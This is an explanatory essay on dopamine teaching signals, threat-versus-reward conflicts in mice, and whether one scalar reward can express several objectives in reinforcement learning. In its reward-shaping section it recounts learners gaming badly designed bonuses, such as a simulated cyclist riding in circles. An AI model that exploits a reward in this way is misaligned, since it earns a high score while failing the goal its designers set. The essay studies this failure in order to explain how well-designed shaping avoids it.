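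Neurons with different time horizons are a harder case. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded from dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks and found that the neurons discounted future reward at different rates. A neuron's rate in one task was correlated with its rate in the other. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats the time horizon is longest in the ventral striatum, shorter in the inner dorsal striatum and shortest in the outer dorsal striatum. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, found that neurons in mice varied in their tuning to reward size as well as in their discounting. The team reconstructed a map of how much reward was likely and when from 450 milliseconds of activity after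 a cue.

Different discount factors can conflict even when there is only one reward. Suppose an animal can have 5 drops of water now or 10 drops three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later water is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3 drops now, so waiting is better. With γ = 0.5, it is worth only 1.25, so taking the 5 drops is better. One way to settle the disagreement is to average the values. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away is worth, on average, 1/(1 + t) of what it would be worth now. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, and it can make the animal change its mind. The animal prefers 5 drops now to 10 drops in three steps (5 against 2.5), but if both options are moved ten steps further away, it prefers the 10 drops (0.71 against 0.45).

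In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built a learner out of many small agents, each with its own discount factor, and the learner as a whole discounted hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues see the variety in the neurons they studied as a possible basis for similar discounting in people and animals. Masset told Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that how the brain uses this variety is still an open question. But the animal in this example only ever wants water, so inconsistent choices, or a conflict inside the brain, are clearly not enough to show that an animal has more than one objective.

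### Errors with a direction

A reward prediction error does not identify what differed from expectation, so the standard theory has trouble explaining why dopamine neurons respond to a new flavour of equal value. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) say the original theory is probably too simple, but they argue for extending the idea of a prediction error rather than abandoning it.

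The *sensory prediction error* hypothesis extends it to everything the animal perceives. The brain would run the temporal-difference calculation once for each feature of the world, with the feature in place of the reward. For the taste of vanilla:

δ(vanilla) = vanilla tasted + γM(next state) − M(state)

M is the animal's estimate of how much vanilla it will taste from a given state onward, with later tastes counting for less. The ordinary reward error is then a special case in which the feature is reward. The hypothesis accounts for dopamine's role in learning that one neutral cue follows another. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) supports it, having found that the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine neurons in rats revealed which sensory event the animal had failed to predict. A less radical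 alternative is that dopamine carries the ordinary reward error plus a general signal of surprise, and other brain areas work out what to learn.

If the hypothesis is right, dopamine teaches an animal about different outcomes, but this doesn't show that the animal pursues them. A rat, for example, can learn exactly when to expect vanilla and still be unwilling to give up any water for it.

The difference between signals and objectives is especially clear in models of movement. A mouse that reaches for a food pellet might miss by being too high and too far to the left. Separate errors for height, depth and sideways position would give it more information than one number for the size of the miss. It was unclear whether dopamine neurons could deliver separate errors, because their axons branch widely and, especially, because the dopamine they release diffuses. Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility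 of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, simulated a network that had to produce a 200-millisecond movement-like pattern in four dimensions. Four dopamine cells carried one error each, and their axons released dopamine at random points, so every striatal neuron received its own mix of all four errors.

After 5,000 attempts, the network with blended errors was clearly more accurate than one in which all striatal neurons received the same dopamine signal. A uniform signal worked no better than switching off learning in the striatum. The blends are usable because the connections leading out of the striatum also learn, gradually adjusting until each neuron's random blend roughly indicates how that neuron affects the output. This is called *feedback alignment*. When the dopamine spread too widely, every neuron received the same blend and the advantage disappeared.

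The simulation shows that diffuse axons do not rule out a vector of errors, but not that the brain uses one. Wärnberg and Kumar assume that the dopamine cells already have the four errors, and they acknowledge that direct evidence for learning in the connections out of the striatum is scarce. They propose an experiment in which light excites some dopamine terminals and inhibits others, scrambling the pattern of dopamine while keeping the total the same. If the pattern matters, the animal should learn movements less well. The mouse wants the pellet, and even a positive result would not mean that it wants correct height, depth and sideways position as separate goods.

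Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, approached the issue from the other direction, setting an objective and seeing what dopamine signals emerged. They modelled the mushroom body, where fruit flies learn about smells, with 20 dopamine neurons. They then optimised the wiring so that the model fly would judge correctly whether an odour meant reward or punishment, with a small penalty for excess dopamine activity. They did not specify what the dopamine neurons should signal, yet the neurons came to respond to different things, and a reward prediction error appeared only as a pattern across the population. That a single measure of success produced varied teaching signals is probably the clearest reason not to infer many objectives from many signals, though this is a model of an insect and shows only what can happen.

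Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separates dopamine signals that carry reward errors from those that carry *supervised* errors. After a reward error, the learner knows that things went better or worse than expected, but has to find out by trial and error what it should have done. A supervised error gives the correction for one output. For example, part of the brain might learn to predict when the mouth should water. If food arrives and the mouth is dry, the correction is "more saliva", however well things are going for the animal overall. The separate errors for a reaching paw are also supervised.

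Byrnes's theory, which is based on other people's experiments, suggests that a brain might have a main reward signal and many supervised signals that train particular predictions and reflexes. He also proposes that older brain circuits use some of these predictions to calculate how rewarding a plan is. A prediction of food could then make a plan attractive, so the supervised signal that trained the prediction would have shaped something the animal pursues.

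### Keeping an auxiliary signal auxiliary

Engineers can choose, when they design a system, whether an extra signal enters its objective. In 2016 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced UNREAL, a game-playing system that learned several extra tasks alongside the game. One task was to learn how to change the picture in each patch of the screen as much as possible, and another was to predict from the last few frames whether a reward was coming. These tasks trained the same network that the main policy relied on, so the network learned useful facts about the game even when points were rare. The main policy, which learned from the game's reward, still chose every move. On a set of 3D maze games, UNREAL learned about ten times faster than its predecessor and reached 87 per cent of expert human performance on average.

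Later systems rely more heavily on such tasks. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns a model of its world, largely by reconstructing the images it sees. It then trains its policy inside this model, using the rewards the model predicts and a small bonus for varied actions. Hafner's team found that performance depended more on what the model learned from reconstructing images than on what it learned from predicting reward and value. Most of what Dreamer learns about its world thus comes from a signal unrelated to reward. Yet Dreamer isn't trained to give up reward for an easily reconstructed image, just as UNREAL isn't trained to give up reward for a flickering screen. The extra tasks can still affect which policy the system ends up with, because they influence what the network learns to represent.

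An engineer may prefer to add the extra signal to the reward, for example to guide a learner towards a distant goal. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily go wrong. In the 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a destination. It learned to ride in circles because they gave it a bonus for riding towards the destination and no penalty for riding away.

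In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a *potential*, Φ(s), which can be any guess at how promising the state is. On each move from s to s′, the learner receives its ordinary reward plus:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner gains a state's potential as reward when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. Suppose a mouse starts at a point with potential 2, then passes a junction with potential 5 and a corridor with potential 10. It then reaches food worth 10, where the run ends and the potential is 0. With γ = 0.9, the three shaping rewards are 2.5, 4 and −10. Discounted, they add up to 2.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = −2, the negative of the starting potential.

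If the mouse instead goes back from the junction to the start and tries again, the shaping rewards are 2.5, −3.2, 2.5, 4 and −10, and their discounted sum is again −2. The potential of every state along the way appears once as a gain and once as an equal loss, so only the starting potential is left. Shaping therefore lowers the total for every route by 2 points, from 8.1 to 6.1 for the direct route and from 6.6 to 4.6 for the detour, so whichever policy was best without shaping is still best with it.

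If the mouse instead gets a simple bonus of 3 each time it enters the junction, the direct route is worth 3 + 8.1 = 11.1 and the detour is worth 3 + 2.4 + 6.6 = 12. Going back and forth between the start and the junction forever is worth 15.8, so the best policy never reaches the food that the bonus was meant to help the mouse find.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of shaping preserves the best policy in every environment. Their guarantee doesn't cover a learner that stops short of the best policy. Such a learner may end up with a different policy with shaping than without it, because shaping is meant to change the path of learning.

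### Inner rewards that differ from fitness

A designer might also deliberately give a learner a reward that differs from the real goal. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied this with an analogy to evolution. They separated *fitness*, an outsider's score for a creature's whole life, from the inner reward the creature learns from. They had a simulated creature learn under each of many inner rewards and kept the rewards that led to the highest fitness.

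In one of their simulations, a creature lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness was the time it spent not being hungry. Thirst didn't count toward fitness, but the creature could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best inner reward they found rewarded the creature for relieving its thirst as well as its hunger. A creature rewarded only for being fed had to discover within its short lifetime that drinking made eating possible. Sorg, Singh and Lewis later argued that inner rewards of this kind make up for the learner's limits. A learner with unlimited time and computing power could do no better than to use fitness itself as its reward.

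The experimenters rewarded drinking only as a means to more eating, but for the creature this reward would pass the test for a terminal objective. If they moved the trained creature to a grid where it could eat while thirsty, it would still have reason to leave the food and walk to the water, which would lower its fitness. The reward is part of the return that the creature learns to maximise, unlike UNREAL's extra tasks. It also doesn't cancel out over a lifetime, as a potential-based shaping reward would. The same is true of most curiosity bonuses for as long as they last.

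An animal's teaching signal can serve another objective or be an objective itself. Evolution may have given animals a taste for sugar because sugar usually meant energy. The taste would then have served survival, but an animal that now gives up other things for sweetness is pursuing sweetness as an objective in itself. So we can't tell whether an animal pursues a signal from why the signal evolved or how useful it is for learning.

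### Habits as a hard case

Habits are a difficult case because they can make an animal give something up without any corresponding objective. Suppose a mouse has turned right at a certain tone hundreds of times, so its stored action strength is 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. The experimenters then change the rewards to 5 drops of water on the left and 3 on the right, and the mouse has time to learn this. If it adds four times the action strength to the value of each option, left scores 5 + 0.4 = 5.4 and right scores 3 + 3.6 = 6.6. It therefore turns right and gets two fewer drops on each trial. By the simple version of the test, turning right would count as an objective.

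When the mouse chooses, the habit works exactly like a second reward of up to 4 points for doing the usual thing. But a reward also raises the value of whatever leads to it, so a mouse that enjoyed turning right would learn to seek out the tone, and would press a new lever to hear it. An action prediction error strengthens only the link between the tone and the turn, without making the tone more valuable to hear. This is consistent with mice being indifferent to tail stimulation.

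The test must therefore also require that the learner be willing to give something up to use a route it has not practised. A mouse that gives something up to turn right, but makes no effort to reach a place where it can turn right, has a habit. Turning right has become something it wants if it learns a new way to get there and gives up water to use it.

The same check would help with the delivery robot that drives north in a building whose loading bay is to the south. An engineer could block its usual corridor. If the robot finds an unfamiliar detour to the north end, it is pursuing the wrong goal. If it keeps steering north into the barrier, it may only have a bad habit, which is likely to do less damage in a new building than a goal it can pursue by any available route.

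## How animals settle conflicts between threat, need and reward

When a thirsty mouse turns back from water because something frightening is nearby, it gives up a drink for safety. This suggests that the mouse pursues both, but several different decision rules could produce the same behavior.

Under a *veto*, a threat above a certain level keeps the mouse away however much water is available. Under a *heavy weight*, the brain weighs threat against water but counts threat more. Suppose the water is worth 2, the threat scores 3, and each point of threat counts five times. Approaching is then worth 2 − 15 = −13, so the mouse stays away, but it would approach if the water were worth more than 15. If the same threat were high enough to trigger a veto, the mouse would stay away even from water worth 1,000.

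Threat could also be a *competitor*. One system pushes the mouse towards the water, another pushes it away, and the stronger push wins. On any single day, the mouse's behaviour can look the same as if threat were a weight. But if each system learns separately, an experimenter should be able to weaken one and leave the other intact.

### A threat signal separate from reward

*Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) identifies a candidate for a separate threat system in the tail of the striatum. *Multiple Dopamine Systems* (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019), by two members of the team, describes the experiments. Mice chose between a left and a right port for water, and the team made one port worse by adding a puff of air, adding a bitter taste, or giving less water. Normal mice learned to avoid the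 worse port in all three cases. After the team killed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail, mice no longer avoided the air puff but still avoided the bitter taste and the smaller drink.

In recordings, air puffs and loud sounds excited the dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum, and stronger ones excited them more. Bitter tastes and missing water did not excite them. In the ventral striatum, air puffs, bitter tastes and missing water all reduced dopamine axon activity. Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018), in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, suggest that the tail responds to signs of imminent bodily harm. A rush of air could be a predator, which calls for escape, whereas a bitter taste only calls for a change of plan. They therefore describe value and threat as two separate axes.

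Mice without these neurons still crept up to a new object and darted away when they first met it, as normal mice did. Normal mice often kept this up for more than ten minutes. The mice without the neurons approached just as often, but after a few minutes they stayed longer on each visit. Something other than tail dopamine must therefore make a mouse retreat at first, and tail dopamine seems to keep it retreating. In support of this, using light to release extra dopamine in the tail brought back short visits to a familiar object, and the visits stayed short after the light went off.

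Other work also links the tail to learning about danger. In *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons for auditory threat memories*, Sansalone, Twedell and colleagues (2025) blocked transmitter release from dopamine neurons projecting to the tail in eight mice. These mice froze less than eight controls while learning that a tone signaled danger, and again in a later memory test. In *Dopamine prediction error signaling*, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) report that such neurons carry a prediction error for unpleasant events and that animals need them while learning a fear.

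The threat signal, carried by dopamine in the tail of the striatum, did not dip when an expected air puff failed to arrive, which is odd for a prediction error. Dopamine in the ventral striatum does dip when expected water is missing. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida suggest this difference is useful because a mouse that escapes harm once should not quickly forget the danger. They argue that separate systems can each have their own learning rate and starting assumption about anything new.

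### The monster task

In the port experiments, the mouse could avoid the puff and still drink at the other port. *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice had to choose between safety and water. A door opened from a small, dim shelter into a brighter arena, where a thirsty mouse could run 40 centimetres to a spout for one drop of water. In some sessions a velociraptor mask, the "monster", stood at the far end. When the mouse was about 10 centimetres from the spout, the monster began to lunge back and forth with a loud roar. It continued until the mouse returned to the shelter, but never hurt the mouse.

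Each session had ten trials. The first time, all 24 mice went far enough to set off the monster, and most then fled without drinking, which the team calls *reactive avoidance*. Later that day, mice increasingly turned back before the monster moved (*predictive avoidance*). They also hesitated longer before setting out and turned back closer to the shelter. A motionless monster did little to deter mice that had never seen it move, but mice that had met the moving monster a day earlier went without water on most trials with the motionless one.

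Over three monster sessions, the mice got more and more of the water, mainly because reactive avoidance declined. Mice that set off the monster became more likely to drink anyway. They still ran home faster than in sessions without the monster, and this difference did not fade. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the mice had overcome the threat without completely losing their prediction of it.

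The same monster stopped most mice at first but fewer by the third session, so a fixed veto cannot explain these results. A fixed weight could, but only if the threat score it multiplies had fallen.

Tail dopamine rose when the monster charged but did not respond to water. A large monster caused a bigger response than a small one, and mice avoided the large one more. Among 19 mice, those with larger dopamine responses to the monster avoided it more often (r = 0.69). The responses shrank over the sessions.

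The team then killed the dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum in six mice. With no monster present, these mice got their water as reliably as six controls. With the monster there, the lesioned mice took the water from the first trial and did not learn to turn back early. A drug that raises dopamine levels had the opposite effect when the team infused it into the tail of the striatum. Most untreated mice drank despite a small monster, but treated mice avoided it much more. In another group, which had already met the large monster, the drug delayed the return to drinking.

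The effect on the first trial conflicts with the 2018 experiments, in which the first retreats still occurred. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues point out that an air puff hits the eye directly, whereas the monster is only a possible danger, so a mouse may need to estimate the threat before it flees. This explains the difference from the air-puff results better than the difference from the new-object results, because the new object was also only a possible danger.

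The mice without tail dopamine also ran home from the monster as fast as the controls did. This shows that they had noticed it, but it weakens the argument that a fast escape is evidence of a lasting memory of threat. These mice never learned to turn back early, so their speed may just have been a reaction to the roar. A better test would be to show recovered mice a motionless, silent monster and see whether they still run home quickly.

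### Neurons for avoiding and neurons for overcoming

Dopamine acts on two main types of neuron in the striatum, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. It tends to excite D1 neurons and quieten D2 neurons. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that in the tail of the striatum, the two types have opposite effects on avoidance.

Both types became active when the monster was present. D1 activity rose briefly when the door opened and again when the monster moved. D2 activity climbed steadily from when the door opened until the mouse drank, then dropped. Mice with stronger D1 responses to the monster avoided it more, while mice with higher D2 activity just before the monster moved avoided it less.

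The team killed each type of neuron in separate groups of mice to test whether these differences mattered. Six mice without D1 neurons in the tail of the striatum avoided the monster less than controls from the first day. Twelve mice without D2 neurons behaved much like their controls on the first day and learned to turn back early. On later days, the controls overcame their avoidance and returned to the water, but the mice without D2 neurons did not improve.

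Drugs that act on dopamine receptors gave matching results. In mice without dopamine in the tail of the striatum, activating either D1 or D2 receptors restored avoidance. Activating D2 receptors probably works because it makes the D2 neurons less active. A high dose of the D2 drug also stopped avoidance from fading over the sessions. Dopamine in the tail apparently has to fall before the D2 neurons can help the mouse overcome the threat.

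As a made-up example, suppose that in the first session D1 neurons promote avoidance with a strength of 8 and D2 neurons oppose it with a strength of 3, leaving a net drive of 5 to stay away. If the strengths are 7 and 7 by the third session, the net drive is zero and the mouse is no longer held back, although the D1 neurons have hardly changed. The fear would then be suppressed, and it could return at once if the D2 neurons stopped firing.

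The recordings are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. D2 activity rose over the sessions, while D1 activity seemed to fall, but too little to distinguish from chance. The team tracked D1 activity over time in only six mice, so they could easily have missed a real decline. If the D1 response does fade, the mice are partly forgetting the threat as well as suppressing it.

### Where the decision happens

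The opposing neurons show how the tail could adjust the strength of a threat, but not how the brain weighs that threat against water. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues leave several possibilities open. The tail might send its threat estimate to the value system, which would combine it with the value of the water. The brain might keep the two estimates separate and weigh them differently depending on the situation. Or the tail might respond first and briefly override everything else while slower areas determine the next action.

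Some anatomical evidence supports the veto. Signals from the tail can reach brain areas that trigger escape without passing through the reward system. Sansalone and colleagues found a direct route into the threat system from parts of the cortex that process sound. When they stimulated this route in slices of mouse brain, dopamine neurons in the region that supplies the tail increased their firing from about 1 spike per second to 11, while those in the neighbouring region did not respond. A sudden noise could therefore excite the threat system before the brain has worked out what anything is worth. But a fast connection could also carry a threat signal that is weighed against reward, and the monster task can't distinguish this from a veto because every trial offered the same drop of water. An obvious test is to offer more water and see whether frightened mice behave differently.

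The idea of a reward system competing with a threat system also looks too simple. The preprint *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local evaluation* (Green, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used a monster task to compare the tail of the striatum with the ventral striatum. Killing the dopamine neurons that project to the ventral striatum made mice worse at pursuing distant water, as expected. It also made them worse at avoiding the monster, much as killing the neurons that project to the tail did.

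The two signals nevertheless tracked different things. Ventral dopamine tracked how quickly the mouse was approaching its current goal, whether water or shelter. A temporal-difference error would do the same if places closer to the goal had higher values. Tail dopamine tracked how close the monster was and how the mouse was facing relative to it. A frightened mouse therefore seems to use the tail of the striatum to react to the monster and the ventral striatum to find its way to safety. Damage to the ventral striatum, the supposed reward system, would then make the mouse worse at reaching safety as well as at finding food.

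Dopamine signals also change as animals practice avoiding harm. Northwestern University's *How dopamine helps us learn to avoid bad outcomes* (2025) describes a study that followed animals from novices to experts. Dopamine signals in two brain areas responded differently to bad experiences, and these differences help the brain adapt to how predictable or controllable a situation is.

### Do mice dislike tail dopamine?

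If extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum is unpleasant in itself, it could count against approaching when a mouse decides what to do. If it isn't, the signal may only change how strongly a sight or sound triggers a response. The evidence conflicts. In 2018, Menegas and colleagues stimulated dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum while mice drank at one of two ports, and the mice shifted towards the other port. Siciliano and colleagues describe this stimulation as a punishment. But in 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues found that mice were indifferent to stimulation in the same region.

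The two teams may have stimulated different mixtures of axons, since the tail seems to receive action prediction errors as well as threat signals. Another possibility comes from the monster study. In mice that the team held still, extra tail dopamine made D1 neurons respond more strongly to an unfamiliar sound and light, and the response was still high the next day, when it would normally have faded. Without a sound or light, the extra dopamine did not excite the D1 neurons, although the team tried this in only three mice. Tail dopamine might therefore be unpleasant only when it accompanies something startling. Greenstreet and colleagues had muffled their water valves, which would have removed one startling sound. Nobody has tested this explanation. Testing it would require stimulating the same mice at the same strength with and without a startling noise.

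### How caution fades

A later experiment from Tsutsui-Kimura's laboratory followed the tail signal as mice got used to an unpleasant event. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes the 2026 study, in which one odour came before water, another before an air puff and a third before nothing. Mice soon learned to blink at the odour that predicted the puff. With repetition they blinked less and began to lick earlier in anticipation of the water. The dopamine response to the puff was strong at first and declined over the same period.

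When the researchers used light to prevent the decline, mice got used to the puff more slowly and sought the water less effectively. In the opposite experiment, according to a Japanese summary from Hokkaido University (2026), mice without tail dopamine failed to avoid the threat and learned about the water sooner. An earlier version of the study, *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, describes the benefit to reward learning as indirect. Getting used to the puff seems to free the mouse to learn about something else.

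This is good evidence that the level of tail dopamine affects how quickly caution fades. However, it is unclear whether the stimulation itself is unpleasant. If it is, the light may have given the mice a new punishment instead of preserving their response to the old one. The odours also came on separate trials, so the mice never had to accept a puff to drink.

An animal's caution can fade either because the expected event stops happening or because the animal gets used to it. Mice that stopped fearing the monster had correctly learned that it was a false alarm. Mice also stopped bracing for the air puff, even though it kept coming and they still predicted it correctly, presumably because a puff of air does no lasting damage.

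### Hunger and the price of staying safe

Need also affects how much danger an animal will accept. Researchers can study this with AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal is short of energy. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse behave as if it were hungry, so researchers can change the need without starving the animal.

Jikomes, Ramesh and colleagues (2016) stimulated AgRP neurons in fed mice shortly before food became available, and the mice then went after the food despite a threat (*Preemptive Stimulation of AgRP Neurons in Fed Mice Enables Conditioned Food Seeking under Threat*). Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) compared hunger with other drives and found that it could suppress thirst, anxious behaviour, innate fear and interest in other mice, though often only when the mice could get at food (*Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition*).

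That condition helps distinguish between the possible rules. If hunger raised the level of threat needed to trigger a veto, hungry mice should be bolder everywhere. If hunger makes food count for more, they should be bolder where there is food to gain, which is closer to what Burnett and colleagues found. A hungry mouse could then go ahead even if it saw the threat as just as great.

Need also affects what an animal finds out. Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, argue that when people lose little by avoiding a danger, they have little reason to check whether it is real, so they keep avoiding it. After a car crash, someone who can easily take the bus may never drive again, while someone who would lose their job without a car has to try. The mice in the monster task were thirsty, so they had a reason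 to return to the monster, where they could discover that it was harmless. A mouse with plenty of water in its shelter would probably have stayed there and remained afraid.

With long training, avoidance can become a habit that persists even when its outcome loses value. Badarnee and colleagues cite experiments in which animals learned to avoid harm by an action that produced a safety signal. When the experimenters made the signal less valuable, animals with moderate training avoided less, but those with long training carried on as before.

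### A priority that experience can reverse

In the first session with a monster, threat acts almost like a veto on drinking, but by the third session the same mouse is more likely to drink in front of it. Threat is best described as having a learned priority that depends on the animal's state and that experience can reverse. It comes first when something is new and alarming, but hunger or thirst can outweigh it if food or water is within reach, and repeated exposure without harm weakens it. The opposite effects of D1 and D2 neurons suggest that competition between them in the tail of the striatum sets the strength of this priority. How the brain then combines this priority with the value of water remains unknown.

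This rule suits a mouse, which will die of thirst if it never leaves its shelter. It could be dangerous in an AI system that has to avoid rare disasters, because a record without accidents is weak evidence that disasters won't happen. The mice in the main behavioural experiment had thirty trials with the monster. Suppose it had killed one mouse in every thousand approaches. A mouse that approached it thirty times would have had a 97 per cent chance of coming to no harm (0.999³⁰), in which case its caution would have faded just as it did with a harmless toy. A robot that learned the same way and made 10,000 approaches with the same risk would cause about ten accidents.

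Copying the effect of hunger would also make the robot take more risks whenever it fell behind on its task. For a safety limit to hold at all times, engineers have to prevent both the reward and a run of good luck from weakening it, which is the aim of constraints and strict priorities. They could still copy animals' separate threat estimate, which has its own learning rate and which a single safe outcome does little to lower. But if caution never faded, a delivery robot that once mistook a plastic bag for a child would keep stopping for plastic bags until someone corrected it.

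## What a single reward number can and cannot express

How a mouse chooses between water and safety depends on how thirsty it is and what it has learned about the threat. Engineers who want a machine to balance several aims could try to write the whole trade-off into one reward number, or they could use a vector reward, with one entry per aim, and a separate rule for combining the entries. In 2021, four reinforcement learning researchers argued that maximising a single number could account for every form of intelligence, and twelve others published a reply. Later theorems have settled part of the dispute.

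### Three ways to deliver lunch

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the loop of states, actions and rewards is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. In a *multi-objective* Markov decision process, each step's reward is a vector, so a policy's expected return is also a vector.

Suppose a delivery robot carries lunches to a north building and a south building, and scores one point per lunch in a separate entry for each building. It has three policies to choose from:

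- A takes 10 lunches a day to the north building and none to the south, which scores (10, 0).
- B takes 10 to the south building and none to the north, which scores (0, 10).
- C goes back and forth between the buildings and loses time on the way, so it scores (4, 4).

Switching from any of these policies to another leaves one of the buildings worse off. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies for which no available alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A policy that scored (3, 4) would not be on the front, because C gives the north building more and the south building the same.

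The front narrows the choice but doesn't make it, so the robot still needs a scalarization. The simplest is a weighted sum. If the north building has weight w and the south building has weight 1 − w, the scores are:

A = 10w

B = 10(1 − w)

C = 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so A or B scores at least 5 and C never wins. On a graph, C lies in a dent below the straight line from A to B. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* that weighted sums cannot find policies where the Pareto front is concave. The rule "maximise the smaller entry" picks C, because it gives C a score of 4 and both A and B a score of 0.

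### Tossing a coin

The robot could also toss a coin every morning, then follow A on heads and B on tails. Each building would get 5 lunches a day on average, more than it gets under C.

| Policy | Average for north | Average for south | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each day's smaller entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

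The coin toss wins in one of the last two columns and C wins in the other, because the columns apply the rule at different times. The *utility of expected returns* averages the returns first and then applies the rule f, while the *expected utility of returns* applies the rule to each episode and then averages the results:

utility of expected returns = f(E[return])

expected utility of returns = E[f(return)]

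Ding and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter and a patient. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling over the year can accept an occasional traffic jam, and so cares about averages. A patient choosing between treatments with different side effects cares about the single outcome they will get. The coin toss would be best if the robot carried letters that could wait a day, but with lunches it leaves people in one building without food every day, so C is best.

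The example therefore counts against weighted sums only if the rule applies to each day separately, or if the robot must commit to one of the three policies. Under a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, and choosing between two policies by coin toss never scores higher than the better policy.

### The claim that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence arise because they help an agent collect reward. The paper builds on Richard Sutton's older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues say that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and cautious or risk-seeking attitudes. They treat multi-objective learning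 as a solution to special cases. McGill University's lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better slogan, which leaves open whether a goal has to be one number.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a single number expresses too few goals, adapts badly when goals change, does not match biology and is unsafe. Their objections bear on three different claims, which people often run together:

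- An agent needs a final ranking of its options in order to choose.
- That ranking must come from adding up a reward for each step.
- The agent must learn from the sum alone, without seeing what went into it.

The claim that an agent needs a ranking is hard to dispute. The robot can't follow A, B and C on the same day, and if it tosses a coin, it has ranked the coin toss first. Vamplew and colleagues accept this, since the systems they propose use a utility function to choose between trade-offs. They also argue that vector rewards are the general case, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. That is true of the rewards, but an agent still needs a ranking to choose between vectors. The other two claims are much easier to dispute.

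### When a sum of rewards is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a sum of rewards can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are complete records of what an agent saw and did, and between gambles over histories. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

1. *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
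2. *Transitivity*: preferences never go round in a circle.
3. *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted.
4. *Continuity*: if someone likes apples best and chocolate least, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to them as a banana.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two possible futures may shrink the gap between them, by a factor γ that depends on the step, but cannot create a gap or reverse it.

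The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that a single utility number for each history can represent the preferences. A designer can turn this utility into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the change in utility since the previous step, but that reward may depend on the whole history so far. Bowling and colleagues prove that a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, can express the preferences if and only if the fifth axiom also holds. The discount factor may then vary from step to step.

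The lunch robot passes the first four tests if its utility is the smaller of the day's two totals. It fails the fifth because after a lunch for one building, the next should go to the other. If each reward is the change in utility, delivering north and then south gives rewards of 0 and 1, while delivering north twice gives 0 and 0. Each reward is a single number, but the robot can't predict it from its position and action alone.

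A single reward can still work if the robot's state includes the day's tally. The payment then depends only on the state and action, so it is an ordinary Markov reward that leads the robot to choose C. This makes the learning problem larger, because with up to 10 lunches for each building, there are 121 possible tallies for every position of the robot.

The same reply applies to an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). An agent on a grid may move north, south, east or west but must never change direction. If "always north" and "always east" are both best, then north and east must both be best moves in every square, so a zigzag between them is just as good. A Markov reward can rule out the zigzag only if the state includes the agent's earlier direction.

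Abel and colleagues also show that such tasks are common. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and drew 200 random tasks at a time in small artificial worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward that made all the acceptable policies equally good and better than the rest. Fewer tasks had such a reward as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

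### Goals that memory cannot rescue

The designer of the robot that carries letters wants to maximise the smaller of the two *averages*. A and B both score 0 under this rule, so they are equally good. Independence requires that a coin toss between them be no better than B, but the coin toss scores 5. No reward can therefore express this preference, even if the robot remembers the entire day.

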